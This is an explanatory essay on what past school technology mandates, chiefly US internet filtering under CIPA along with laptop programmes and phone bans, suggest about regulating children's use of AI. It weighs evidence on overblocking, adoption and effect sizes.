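# What Past Classroom Technology Mandates Teach About Governing AI Used by Children

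## What counts as a classroom technology mandate, and how can one tell whether it worked?

A classroom technology mandate is a binding rule, or a condition attached to public money, that requires schools or their suppliers to adopt, limit or remove a technology. Since about 2000, governments have told schools to filter the internet, hand out laptops, watch what pupils do on screen, lock away phones and protect pupils' records. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and school systems added rules on children's use of artificial intelligence.

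The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools that want subsidised internet access to keep obscene or harmful images from pupils. In the Rockwood School District, outside St. Louis, the web filter also blocked schoolwork, according to *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup. A high school junior tried to read analyses of the *Odyssey* for a language arts class, and a middle school student looked for pictures of people's eyes for an art project. Both saw a notice that the site "does not comply with the filtering requirements" of a federal law or of the district. The district had the filter the law required, but a pupil lost a homework source that the law did not require it to block. These incidents don't show whether the filter also protected children from harmful material.

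Researchers can check the record of more than two decades of these rules. Some may have reduced harm to children, while others mainly blocked useful material, burdened poorer pupils or generated paperwork. Legislators and school boards are now turning to the same few kinds of rules for AI, so it matters which ones had which effects.

### Five kinds of instrument

A school can refuse a condition on funding if it gives up the money. CIPA set such a condition on E-Rate, the US programme that subsidises internet access for schools and libraries. According to *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms*, a report from NCES, the federal education statistics office, from the funding year that began on July 1, 2001, schools could receive E-Rate discounts only if they certified that they enforced a safety policy that included filtering or blocking technology. Schools that received only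 telecommunications services were exempt.

A ban forbids a use outright. For example, on September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI through 8th grade, meaning AI that pupils use directly to produce text, images or other content (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

With public purchase, the government buys the devices itself, as Peru did from 2008 when it began giving laptops to primary school pupils.

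A product rule binds the company that makes a product, not the school or the child. For example, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's teachers' union, wanted more of this approach in the city's AI policy. "Let's start at the source," he said in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), rather than expect teachers to work out afterwards whether their software fits the policy.

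Guidance with training binds nobody, so it is not strictly a mandate. It belongs in the comparison because governments usually use it instead of one. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, received 607 responses to its survey *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) between January and March 2026. In the survey, 79% of districts reported having AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier, and 70% had a programme to train teaching staff on generative AI tools. No more than 18% of respondents wanted formal state requirements on any AI topic.

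Actual policies combine these. New York paired its ban with supervised pilots in high schools and a review of every technology tool its schools use, so it will be hard to attribute any later change to one part.

### From the rule to the harm

All five depend on the same sequence. Someone writes the rule, schools adopt the measure, children's exposure to what the rule targets changes, and, if the theory behind the rule was right, harm changes. Evidence that one step happened does not show that the next one did.

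The claim that 98% of schools have a filter comes from AASL's *Filtering in Schools* (2012), a survey of US school librarians, and it is about adoption. Even as a measure of adoption it is imprecise, since only 94% of the librarians who listed their school's methods named filtering software; others on the list were supervision and signed use policies. It also doesn't show how much of the adoption the law caused. In 2001, the year the E-Rate condition took effect, NCES found that 96% of public schools with internet access already used some technology or procedure to control what students saw, and that 87% of those schools used blocking or filtering software. Some presumably rushed to comply, while others may have bought a filter before the law required one.

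Whether students are still exposed to blocked material is a separate question. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reported surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, in which 97% of teachers said their school filtered the web. Among respondents at schools with filters, 75% of teachers said students got round them, and 62% of students said they had done so themselves. A Rockwood sophomore told The Markup that they would find a page on their phone using cellular data, email the file to themselves and open it on the school laptop. The sophomore was doing homework, but could have used the phone to reach anything else the filter blocked.

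Exposure can also fall sharply without the hoped-for benefit. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied US schools that made pupils seal their phones in lockable pouches for the day. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Phone signals on campus during school hours, including those from adults' phones, were down about 30% by the third year. Average test scores hardly moved. Students' reported well-being fell in the first year but was above its starting level by the second year after adoption. The rule changed behaviour, but its effect on harm depended on which harm was measured and when.

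This pattern is common enough that Matthew Kraft (2020), an education researcher at Brown University, treats it as a rule of thumb to expect smaller effects on outcomes further down the causal chain. In one of Kraft's examples, coaching teachers changes how they teach (by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit explained below) much more than it changes what their students learn (by 0.18).

### What each kind of evidence can show

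In a randomised trial, such as the one of Peru's laptops, a lottery decides which schools or pupils get a programme. The lottery removes systematic differences between the groups, so any later gap between them comes from the programme or from chance. Such trials provide the best evidence of cause in education research, but their results may not apply to all schools. Kraft notes that schools are more likely to join a study when they expect to benefit. A national law also usually takes effect everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group for a trial.

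A natural experiment uses the fact that some schools change before others for reasons the researcher does not control. Allcott and colleagues compared the change in schools that adopted pouches with the change over the same years in similar schools that did not. If scores rose three points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect would be one point. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pouches. The researchers checked this using the years before adoption. For one outcome, classroom attention, they found signs that the groups were already changing differently, so they advise caution about that result. Most adopting schools had previously had looser phone rules, such as leaving the decision to the teacher, and most comparison schools had no strict physical restriction. The study therefore compares a strict rule with looser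 ones, and comparing a ban with no rule at all might give a different result.

Surveys are good at showing how common an experience is. About 70% of both students and teachers in the *Out of Step* surveys said that filters had kept students from content they needed for an assignment, which a trial would not have shown. But answers depend on who is asked (74% of parents knew their child's school used a filter, against 97% of teachers), and a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools...* reported that half of students felt less connected to their teacher when using AI in class. CSBA's *AI's risks and benefits according to teachers and students*, a summary from California's school boards association, adds that risks such as data breaches rise with the amount of AI a school uses. This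 correlation does not show that AI causes the breaches, because a school that buys a lot of AI probably buys a lot of other software too, which can also leak data.

Opinion polls and public consultations are even further removed from classroom outcomes. Margetta Morgan (2026), in *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, reports a poll of over 2,000 registered voters, which is evidence of what voters want but not of what happens in classrooms. The US government's early review of filtering had a similar limit. Congress ordered the Commerce Department to evaluate whether the technology met schools' needs, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, relied largely on public comments for its *Report to Congress*. NTIA found "a great deal of satisfaction" with internet safety policies among people who chose to comment.

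Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared evaluations of the same education programmes and found that those developers ran or paid for showed effects 1.7 times as large as independent ones. They suspect, on partial evidence, that developers withhold disappointing results. When announcing the moratorium, New York's mayor told reporters that the only studies showing AI benefits for younger pupils came from companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). If Wolf and colleagues are right, readers should discount such studies heavily but not dismiss them.

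A product's counts of its own activity need the same care, because they can overstate how much protection it provides. The Markup found that the filters of 16 districts logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in about a month, but many of those blocks were single advertisements or images on a page that otherwise loaded. Neither "porn" nor "nudity" was among the ten most-blocked categories in any of the 13 districts that disclosed categories.

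### Reading an effect size

Researchers studying laptops, phones and filters use different tests, so they often convert their results to a common unit called an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose pupils with a new programme average 510 on a test, pupils without it average 500, and the standard deviation is 100. The effect size is (510 − 500) ÷ 100, or 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

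That effect is not even small by the convention of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who put small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. But Cohen drew on a few laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft looked at almost 750 randomised trials in education. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the median effect was 0.10, and Kraft proposes calling anything under 0.05 small and anything over 0.20 large. Failure is common on this scale. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, reports that 36% of effects on standardised achievement were below 0.05. The phone pouches' best academic result, in high schools, was about 0.024, or just under one percentile point.

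Effect sizes from different studies are less comparable than they look. In the invented example, if the same ten-point gain had occurred among pupils whose scores spread half as widely, with a standard deviation of 50, the effect size would have doubled to 0.20 with no extra learning. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) found that in reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries, one additional word read per minute corresponded to anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study. Their data cover young readers, so the exact range may not apply to teenagers' maths scores, but the same arithmetic does. A gap of a few hundredths between a laptop study and a phone study is therefore too small to show which policy worked better.

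### Overblocking, underblocking and compliance theater

Any rule that screens material can make two kinds of error: overblocking, which is blocking material the rule was not meant to block, and underblocking, which is letting through material it was meant to block. In a Northern California Spanish class, overblocking meant that every Telemundo link the teacher had chosen opened on a picture of a padlock (The Markup, *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*, 2025). Another class could not reach Emily Dickinson's letters because the district blocked the whole Internet Archive, a free digital library (The Markup, *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too*, 2024).

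When harmful pages are rare, a filter that seems accurate can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose pupils request 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of those but also blocks 5% of the harmless pages. It then blocks 495 harmless pages, about 85% of everything it blocks. Loosening the filter to block fewer harmless pages will usually raise the number of harmful pages it misses above the current ten.

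Whether a block counts as an error also depends on whose rule one applies. *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (The Markup, 2024) found that filters in the districts it covered blocked games and social media much more often than porn. Many administrators wanted this. Such blocks are correct under the district's policy but are overblocking under CIPA, whose terms are much narrower. One therefore has to judge the mandate by CIPA's terms and the district by its own policy.

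Compliance theater means visible steps that satisfy a rule on paper without reducing the harm it was written for. Internet use contracts may be an example. According to NCES, among schools that controlled internet access in 2001, 80% had a contract for parents to sign and 75% had one for students. Signed contracts are easy to file and audit, but a child who signs one may browse just as before. The adoption figures don't show whether that happened. Calling a measure theater requires evidence about exposure and harm, and where nobody has collected it, we don't know whether the label fits.

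### The harms at issue

People who argue about these mandates often have different harms in mind. CIPA addresses exposure to harmful content. Another harm is lost learning, which can come from the technology, as when a phone distracts a student, or from the rule, as when a filter causes a class to lose a 90-minute Spanish lesson.

Children can lose privacy through data breaches, but also through measures meant to protect them. About one teacher in four told Laird and colleagues that their school had a large-scale data breach in the 2023–24 school year, and 88% said their school used activity monitoring software, which scans what students type, search or store and alerts adults. Emotional harm covers distress, isolation and unhealthy attachment. Critics of companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or confidant, worry about unhealthy attachment. One student in five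 told the Center for Democracy and Technology that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI.

A policy can improve one of these and worsen another. Allcott and colleagues estimate that suspensions rose by roughly 16% in the year schools adopted phone pouches, a harm that anyone looking only at phone use would miss.

Any of these effects can be unequal, because the same rule can burden some children more than others. In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said that web filtering could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty. A pupil with a laptop and an internet connection at home can finish the blocked reading there. Catherine Ross, a law professor who has written on school censorship, told The Markup that the blocks worried her most for pupils "whose only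 access is through sites that are controlled by the school".

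## Did mandatory internet filters keep harmful material from children?

No one knows how much harmful material CIPA's filters have kept from American pupils, because neither the law nor the agencies that applied it required anyone to measure this. Almost every school adopted some form of control within a few years. Researchers who tested whether filters change what children see mostly studied homes, and their results conflict.

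### How the law works

CIPA enforces filtering by attaching a condition to E-Rate funding. E-Rate pays between 20% and 90% of a school's bill for eligible services, depending on pupils' household income and on whether the school is rural or urban. Schools received about $12 billion from 2000 to 2003, according to Jaeger and Yan's *One Law with Two Outcomes* (2009). About 82% of public schools received E-Rate money in the last funding year before the filtering condition began, which meant that few could realistically refuse it.

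To get E-Rate discounts on internet access or internal wiring, a school must block three categories of image. It must block obscenity and child pornography, both defined in federal criminal law, for adults as well as children. For users under 17, it must also block images "harmful to minors". *CIPA*, guidance from USAC, the company that administers E-Rate, defines these as images that, taken as a whole and with minors in mind, appeal to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion. They must also show sexual acts or genitals in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. An anatomical diagram for a biology lesson does not meet this definition. Written text is not covered either, however explicit, because CIPA's categories include only pictures.

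The school must also adopt an internet safety policy that covers pupils' access to inappropriate material, their safety in email and chat rooms, hacking, and the disclosure of their personal information. The policy must provide for monitoring what pupils do online. Before adopting it, the school must give public notice and hold at least one public meeting.

Someone in authority then certifies on a federal form that the school complies. An auditor may later ask for the policy, evidence of the meeting, a description of the filter and proof that it was running, such as a log of its hours, but a school can pass the audit without anyone checking what its pupils saw. Schools must keep these records for at least ten years, and a school that knowingly breaks its certification must repay its discounts for the period the certification covered.

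CIPA's E-Rate rules also let staff turn the filter off while an adult is using the computer for research or another lawful purpose. The rules don't require staff to do so, although people often describe this as an adult's right. A separate part of CIPA, which covers Department of Education grants, allows staff to lift the filter for pupils too. Some schools told NTIA that the two standards confused them and made them reluctant to lift filters at all, for fear of breaking the law.

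### The Supreme Court's ruling

The American Library Association and others challenged the parts of CIPA that apply to public libraries. In May 2002, after an eight-day trial, a federal court in Pennsylvania struck those parts down because filters could not block the prohibited images without also blocking a substantial amount of lawful speech. The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three in June 2003 in *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003).

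Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four of the six justices in the majority. He reasoned that a library's internet access is not a public forum, a space the government opens for people to speak in, so a decision to block pornography does not face the strictest First Amendment review. Libraries had always left pornography out of their other collections, so he thought Congress could reasonably set a similar limit on internet access it paid for. He responded to concerns about overblocking by saying that an adult could easily ask staff to disable the filter. Justices Kennedy and Breyer cast the other two votes on narrower grounds. According to a case summary from Oxford University Press, they thought protecting minors justified the policy, particularly because it burdened adults only slightly.

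The ruling therefore relies on staff being willing to lift a filter on request, which the statute permits but does not guarantee. Legal experts told Walsh (2003), a reporter for Education Week, that the opinions left room for further challenges. Schools were not part of the case, though Jaeger and Yan think the decision virtually rules out a similar challenge from them. To decide whether Congress could impose the condition, the justices did not need to establish how much pornography filters kept from children.

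### Adoption without measurement

Jaeger and Yan report that 96% of public schools had implemented CIPA in 2001 and 100% by 2005. The 2001 figure is too high because it is the NCES count of schools that used any method to control internet access, and about 84% had filtering software. Jaeger and Yan also write that only a small portion of schools filtered before the law. If so, CIPA caused most of the adoption, and very quickly.

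Libraries responded differently to the same condition. At least 51% of public libraries filtered in 2008, and among those that did not receive E-Rate money, about 32% had stayed out of the program to avoid CIPA. Schools received roughly 90% of E-Rate funds and libraries about 4%, which probably explains much of the difference. A funding condition produces near-universal adoption when recipients can't afford to refuse the money.

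Within two years hardly any unfiltered schools remained for comparison, so researchers would have needed to ask pupils before 2001 what they were seeing at school and ask again afterwards, and almost none did. In 2009, Jaeger and Yan found that most writing on CIPA was practical advice on installing filters or accounts of people's experiences with them, with little research on the effects on users.

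The government could have collected data on filters from the start. While the Federal Communications Commission, the regulator responsible for E-Rate, was writing its rules, some groups asked it to make schools certify that their filters were effective. Others wanted schools to count how often filters succeeded, failed or blocked appropriate material. The commission declined both requests in its *Report and Order* (2001) because the statute did not call for them and they would burden schools. Opponents had also warned that such counts might violate students' privacy. These objections were reasonable, but the decision meant there would be no national record of filter failures. The commission added that its proceeding was not the place to decide whether filters were fully effective, and noted that Congress had assigned an evaluation to NTIA.

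Congress had asked NTIA only about schools' needs. *Study of Technology Protection Measures in Section 1703* (2003) drew on just 42 public comments, from schools, libraries, associations, academics, government bodies and filter vendors. NTIA identified six needs from them, including local control, staff training and access to lessons that filters might block. Only one directly concerned balancing internet use against protection from inappropriate material.

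Some commenters, including N2H2, a company that sold filters, cited a compilation of 26 laboratory tests, 19 of which had found filters effective. Even a fair laboratory test measures only how a product sorts web pages, not how often pupils come across the pages it misses. NTIA did not survey children or compare schools before and after they installed filters. It concluded that existing technology could meet most, if not all, of the six needs. It recommended that vendors train school staff and that Congress widen the law to cover tools other than filters, but neither change would have shown whether children were seeing less pornography.

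### Evidence from homes

Researchers who asked children what they had seen mostly studied filters that parents had installed. The most favourable results come from a 2005 telephone survey of 1,500 internet users aged 10 to 17 in the United States. Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2007), in *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample*, found that 42% had seen online pornography in the past year, and 66% of those had seen it only when they did not want to. Young people with filtering or blocking software had a lower risk of unwanted exposure.

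*Associations Between Blocking, Monitoring, and Filtering Software* (Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2009) examined unwanted sexual material on the home computer. In homes without preventive software, 43% of young people reported seeing some. Otherwise similar children with filtering, blocking or monitoring software had 65% lower odds of doing so. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 65% lower odds would bring 43% down to roughly 21%. The association held for ages 10 to 15 but was not statistically significant at 16 and 17. Both American studies use data from 2005 and share researchers, so they are not independent confirmations. Parents who install filters may also supervise their children more closely in ways that a survey misses.

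*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) found weaker results. Its first analysis used 2010 interviews with 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 in 25 European countries. Of the children whose parents did not use filters, 23% had seen some kind of online sexual material in the year before the interview, compared with 16% of those whose parents did. The correlation between filtering and exposure was 0.069, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, so filtering accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in who saw such material.

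Przybylski and Nash also borrowed a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. A gap of seven percentage points means that about 15 households must use filters for one more child to see no sexual material in a year. For violent pornography the figure was 77. They had decided that only a figure below ten would count as a worthwhile effect, so they judged the protection too small to matter in practice. That threshold is debatable, because doctors want a low number partly because treatments are costly and can cause harm, while a parent who can switch on a free filter might reasonably accept 15.

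But the seven-point gap probably overstates how well filters worked, because the comparison did not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and younger children see much less sexual material anyway. If filters did nothing and each age group were the same size, the published rates for each age would still produce a gap of about three points.

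Przybylski and Nash then ran a second study with 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient test afterwards. About 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used filters. But 14% of teenagers in filtered homes reported seeing violent pornography, against 7% in unfiltered ones. Filters are unlikely to have caused this difference, and some parents may have turned them on after discovering a problem.

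Przybylski and Nash call this conclusive evidence that filters did not protect young people, which overstates the result. In a sample of this size, the margin of error on the difference between filtered and unfiltered homes is about six percentage points either way. The study makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Both studies also relied on what parents and children reported at one point in time, as Przybylski and Nash acknowledge. They call for randomised trials, which would answer the question much better.

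These findings may conflict with the American ones partly because the teams counted different things. The American researchers asked about unwanted exposure, while Przybylski and Nash counted anything sexual that a teenager had seen, including material they had looked for and possibly health information or music videos. A filter could keep a child from stumbling onto pornography but do little to stop a 15-year-old who wants to find it. However, an earlier study by the same pair, summarised by the Oxford Internet Institute, looked at upsetting experiences online rather than all sexual content. It drew on 1,030 home interviews with British adolescents and found that household filters did not reduce their chance of a recent upsetting experience.

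### Why homes are an imperfect guide to schools

School filters might work better than these results suggest. Technical staff run them, whereas many parents may misremember whether a filter is on. A teacher is often in the room, and pupils have more reason to fear being caught. Selection bias is also less of a problem, because a school may filter to comply with a federal rule rather than in response to an incident.

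For the same reasons, though, a school filter may have less to prevent. If few pupils would look at pornography in a supervised classroom anyway, even an excellent filter would protect only a few. Przybylski and Nash also asked about sexual material children had seen anywhere online, and a school filter covers only part of the day. They question whether mandatory school filtering is still worth its cost, but they can't tell from their data, because they did not study schools.

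*The Effects of Broadband in Schools* (Belo, Ferreira and Telang, 2011) compared schools with different blocking rules, but it measured exam results. It covered more than 900 Portuguese schools that received broadband from late 2005. Schools that used broadband more might differ in other ways, so the study used each school's distance from the telephone exchange, which affects connection speed, to isolate the effect of internet use. It estimated that average use lowered ninth-grade exam scores by 0.76 standard deviations between 2005 and 2008.

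To test whether distraction explained the fall, Belo and colleagues telephoned 344 schools to ask what they blocked. Only 25 blocked YouTube. Between 2005 and 2008, average scores on a 100-point scale rose by about 10.6 points in those schools and 8.8 points in the 319 that allowed it. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that allowing YouTube reduced the gain by about 1.9 points, or 0.33 standard deviations.

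The estimated effect looks very large for education research, partly because the researchers divided by the spread of schools' average scores, which is normally much narrower than the spread of individual pupils' scores. They also asked about blocking in the winter of 2010–11 and assumed that the rules had been the same years earlier, although several schools said they had increased blocking over time. The schools that blocked YouTube were in somewhat richer and better-educated areas. Belo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Even if it is right, it supports blocking a distraction during lessons, which CIPA does not require, and is not evidence about pornography.

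### Phones and the shrinking reach of school filters

A network filter checks each web page request that passes through the school's connection. When a pupil opens the same page on a phone using mobile data, the request goes through the phone company and bypasses the filter. Filtering software installed on a school laptop can keep working when the pupil takes the laptop home, but it does not cover the pupil's phone. CIPA does not cover the phone either, because it applies to the school's own computers.

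CYP Now's *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* reports that British 12- to 15-year-olds spent eight hours a week online in 2005 and almost 19 in 2015. If a pupil spent two hours a week on the school network in both years, the school's filter would have covered a quarter of their internet use in 2005 and about a tenth in 2015. Przybylski and Nash cited growing mobile use outside the home as a reason to put more effort into teaching teenagers to handle what they see, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

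Extending filters to phones may not solve the problem either. By the time of the second British study, mobile companies also offered filters, and broadband providers turned theirs on by default for new customers. Roughly half of parents of 14- and 15-year-olds reported using filters, compared with about a fifth in the 2010 European data. Yet 35% of the British 14-year-olds had seen sexual material in the past six months, while 23% of the European 14-year-olds had seen it in the past year. The surveys covered different countries, so this is not a clean before-and-after test, but it suggests that any protection from filters was small compared with the effects of other changes in how teenagers used the internet.

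### The case for keeping filters

Defenders of filters can accept most of this and still argue that schools should have them. Their best evidence concerns accidental exposure. About 28% of the young people in the 2005 American survey had seen pornography only when they did not want to, and in such cases the user is not trying to get around a filter. The benefit also appeared at the ages when children are least able to deal with what they find. David Finkelhor, who worked on both American studies, told Newswise that the software "looks to be helpful", but stressed that exposure remained "far from zero" among children who had it.

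Accidental exposure can also do harm, though it usually does not. An earlier national survey, *The exposure of youth to unwanted sexual material on the Internet*, found that 25% of young people had come across unwanted sexual pictures in the previous year. Most of those exposed had no negative reaction, but a quarter of them, about 6% of everyone surveyed, were very or extremely upset. Schools teach children as young as five, who could be distressed by a single image on a classroom screen. Neither the American nor the European surveys included children that young.

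The other argument for filtering is that parents expect schools to do it. Half of British parents in the 2018 study used filters at home, which is some sign of this, although default settings make it hard to tell how many chose to. The argument does not depend on exposure studies. Few people would expect a school library to produce trial evidence before excluding pornography, and Rehnquist's comparison with library collections rests on much the same intuition. This is a reasonable defence of blocking the images that CIPA names, but a much weaker one of blocking the many other things that school filters block.

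## Why do school filters block so much harmless material?

CIPA requires schools to block a narrow set of images. The filters schools buy mostly block whole categories of website, so they also block much that the law does not cover. Districts choose how many categories to block, and CIPA gives them a reason to choose too many because they can lose federal money for blocking too little but face no penalty for blocking too much.

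### How a filter sorts the web

The company that makes a filter gives each website one or more labels, such as pornography, games, news or shopping. A district's technology staff choose which labels to block, and the software blocks any site with one of those labels unless staff make an exception for it. The Markup found that districts routinely had to make such exceptions.

A harmless page can be blocked because the filter company mislabelled it, or because the district blocked a label that covers too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group, found examples of both. A filter called SurfControl classed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit, perhaps because it discussed the period. Another, N2H2's Bess, blocked a list of one school's community partners under "Free Pages", a category for sites on free web hosts. That label was accurate, but using a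 free host does not make a page harmful to children.

District staff can't easily check which sites a category contains, because filter companies treat that information as proprietary. Category names can also mislead them. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites and is not meant to include pornography. An administrator who went by the name alone might well block it to comply with CIPA. The list of things to block also keeps growing. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* that filter companies now sell tools that hide Google's AI summaries.

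### What a stricter setting costs

*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick, Hansen and colleagues, 2002), published in the medical journal JAMA, measured how much health information filters block when they are set to block more categories. The University of Michigan researchers tested six leading filters at three levels of strictness, according to InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. They checked how many of 586 recommended teen health sites the filters blocked, and separately how much pornography.

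| Setting | Teen health sites blocked, of 586 | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 0.5% (about 3) | 87% |
| Middle | 2.5% (about 15) | 90% |
| Strictest | 23% (about 135) | 91% |

A school that moved from the middle setting to the strictest would have blocked one more pornographic site in every hundred and about 120 more of the health sites.

The tradeoff is this poor because the loosest setting already blocked the pornography category, where the companies had put most of the pornography they knew about. Each stricter setting blocked more categories, which contained a little more pornography and a lot of other material. The companies had presumably not found or had mislabelled most of the pornography that still got through at the strictest setting, and blocking more categories is a clumsy way to catch it.

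*See No Evil* (2002), a summary from KFF, the health foundation that commissioned the research, concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, as long as schools avoided the strictest settings. Few institutions seem to have chosen the loosest settings. InternetNews described a survey of 20 school districts and library systems in which only one had. The sample is small, but the result fits what later investigators found.

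EFF and the Online Policy Group searched Google for every topic in the official curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, and collected up to 50 results for each. EFF then ran the results through two widely used filters. It tested Bess with a public high school's settings and SurfControl with a tool the company provided.

Bess blocked 3.24% of 973,215 results. SurfControl blocked only 0.28% when set to ten categories that a company representative described as schools' main concerns. With every category switched on, it blocked about 70%, although EFF thought it unlikely that many schools did this. The choice of categories could therefore change how much SurfControl blocked by a factor of about 250.

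The researchers then read a sample of the blocked pages and asked whether a court would find that CIPA required the block. They concluded that it did not for 291 of the 294 Bess pages they could open and 315 of the 324 SurfControl pages. EFF reported this as an overblocking rate of 97% to 99%. That rate is a share of the blocked pages, and both filters let through the great majority of results. It also counts as errors many pages that a school might have wanted to block for other reasons. The rate is higher because the searches were for curriculum topics, which rarely turn up pornography.

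There are reasons to be cautious about the study. EFF presented it as evidence for the legal fight against CIPA, and its own researchers judged which pages the law covered. The study reported that SurfControl had mislabelled 78% of a sample of pages in its sexually explicit category, but gave the count as 87 of 93, which is 94%. N2H2 declined to add a response to the report, and SurfControl had not replied when EFF published it, four days after contacting the company. But the researchers also rated the blocked pages with an industry content-rating system. On that measure, at most 5% of Bess's blocks and 9% of SurfControl's could have been relevant to CIPA, so the broad finding holds up.

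The filters missed some pornography too. EFF searched the text of unblocked pages for sexual terms and found nine that CIPA would probably cover. This method could not find pages with explicit pictures and little text, so the true number was probably higher.

Both tests used the web and the filtering products of more than twenty years ago, so today's error rates may be quite different. The general trade-off probably still holds, because filters still work by category.

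### What districts block now

The Markup's 2024 investigation gives the most detailed recent picture of what school filters block. Its reporters asked 26 districts for about a month's records of blocked websites, and 16 supplied some. Nine refused on cybersecurity grounds, and one said it did not have the records. The sample began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, so the findings may overstate how often American schools block sensitive topics.

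Most of the 1.9 billion blocks in these records had little to do with CIPA. Besides games and social media, the most frequently blocked categories included advertisements, entertainment and search engines. Pornography reached the top twenty only in Palm Beach County and Seattle. In four districts, one of the three most-blocked categories was a catch-all for sites the filter could not label or did not manage, so the filter blocked some sites only because it did not recognise them.

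The records of blocked sites included those of the Merriam-Webster dictionary and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but technology staff in two districts said such sites were blocked only for guests on the network, who get stricter settings. Other blocks did affect pupils. Those in Manatee County, Florida, couldn't open the local public library's catalogue. Eight of the 13 districts that disclosed categories blocked sites labelled sex education or abortion.

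Twelve of the 13 blocked social networking sites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said in 2011 that blanket bans on social media were inconsistent with CIPA, but districts still impose them. The trade publication K-12 Dive reported that 77% of districts in CoSN's 2026 survey said they banned social media on school-issued devices.

Overblocking on this scale affects ordinary schoolwork. In surveys by Laird and colleagues, 46% of students at schools with filters said a filter had kept them from material they needed at least three times in the 2023–24 school year. Some of the blocked material concerned contested subjects. In the same surveys, 28% of teachers said their school blocked LGBTQ+ content, and 27% said it blocked content about the history of racism in the United States.

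These answers, from the summer of 2024, appear to be the latest national figures on filtering. The Center for Democracy and Technology's next report, *Hand in Hand*, covered AI, deepfakes and activity monitoring, according to a summary by the campaign group Defend Youth Rights.

### The lopsided penalty

If a technology officer allows a category they are unsure about and a pupil finds pornography there, the district may face angry parents, press coverage and questions about its E-Rate certification. If the officer blocks it and a pupil loses a homework source, the pupil will probably give up or use a phone, and the officer may never hear about it. CIPA lets the FCC withhold subsidies from districts that do not filter out pornography, but it sets no penalty for excessive filtering.

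Christopher Harris, a school administrator who chaired an advisory committee of the American Library Association, supported open access as a librarian but worried as an administrator with a legal duty to protect pupils, according to School Library Journal's *ALA Report Confirms Negative Impact of Filtering on Student Learning*. Harris said a teenager who downloaded pornography at a public library would probably just be told to leave, while the same incident at a school could end up in the tabloids. The article covered a 2014 report from the association, which found that schools throughout Rhode Island were blocking 89 categories of content.

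*Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content and games* (Mader, 2026) reported that pupils were still getting around their schools' blocks. Repeated evasion is also likely to lead a district to block more, which does little to stop determined pupils and gets in the way of those who follow the rules.

But the legal risk is smaller than many districts seem to believe. A school must repay its discounts if it knowingly breaks its certification, and a filter that misses a site is unlikely to count as a knowing violation. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked districts in 2011 to unblock educational sites about gay and transgender people, some replied that doing so would violate CIPA, according to *ACLU: Campaign Against LGBT Filtering Is Effective* (Quillen, 2011). Unblocking the sites would not have violated the law, because they did not contain the images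 it describes. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told The Markup that CIPA was "a handy crutch" for censorship the law does not justify.

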